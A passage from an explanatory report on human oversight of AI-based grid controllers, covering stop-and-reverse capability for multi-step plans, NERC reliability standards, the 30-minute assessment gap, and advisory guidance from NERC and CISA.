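The power to stop and reverse is harder to provide for a combined plan. Suppose the invented plan had opened line A first and raised the local station's output second, and the operator pressed stop in between. The station would still be at 60 MW, so with the actual demand of 340 MW, losing line B would put 280 MW on line C, or 112% of its limit. The stop would therefore have left the grid in an unsafe state. Stopping after the first step in the order the controller actually proposed would leave the town with extra local generation and all three lines. Whether a stop button meets the legal requirement can thus depend on the order of the actions, which a computer can check before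 the operator approves the plan.

The operator may also be unable to reverse a plan right away, because a power station needs time to change its output again or a maintenance crew is already working on the open line. Before approving an action, the operator should know how long it will take to undo.

### Binding rules and advice in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards that are mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Many Canadian provinces enforce them too. The standards that matter most for learned controllers set duties for the grid company that apply whichever tool it uses.

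| Standard | What it requires | What it means for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-001 | The company must act to keep its part of the grid reliable and ensure an assessment of current conditions and possible outages at least every 30 minutes | The company remains responsible when it follows a controller's proposal |
| TOP-010 | The company must have procedures for dealing with poor data and poor-quality analysis in these assessments | These cover the controller only if the company uses it in the assessments |
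| PER-003 | Certified operators must staff the control room | A controller cannot replace them |
| PER-005 | The company must train operators for the reliability tasks they perform | If checking plans becomes such a task, training has to include it |
| CIP-010 | For the more critical computer systems, the company must record software versions and authorise changes | This could help to establish which version of the controller was in use |

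These standards require evidence of compliance, but none requires a company to explain why a tool recommended an action or to keep the alternatives it offered. Under TOP-001, for example, companies keep operator logs and voice recordings for at least 90 days. These records could show that the operator in the invented event ordered 10 MW, but not necessarily that the controller had proposed 40 MW.

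The 30-minute rule also allows a short plan to go unassessed until it is complete. The company would comply by assessing the grid at 13:45 and 14:15, even though the operator raised the station's output and opened line A in between. If demand had reached 340 MW by 14:15, the second assessment would show that losing line B would overload line C, and the operator would have five minutes to act before the lightning struck. The rule does not require simulating each step before approval, which would give more warning.

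NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations discusses how these tools could support operators and the risks of relying on the tools. It is advisory and creates no new duties.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies say that people remain responsible for safety. They recommend that companies first decide whether they need AI for a task, then test the AI, keep people involved in important decisions and make sure that the equipment can fail safely. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it stops working.

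This guidance addresses AI more directly than the NERC standards do, but it is not binding. A company running a learned controller in North America could therefore comply with every binding standard in the table without testing whether its operators can recognise a faulty plan.
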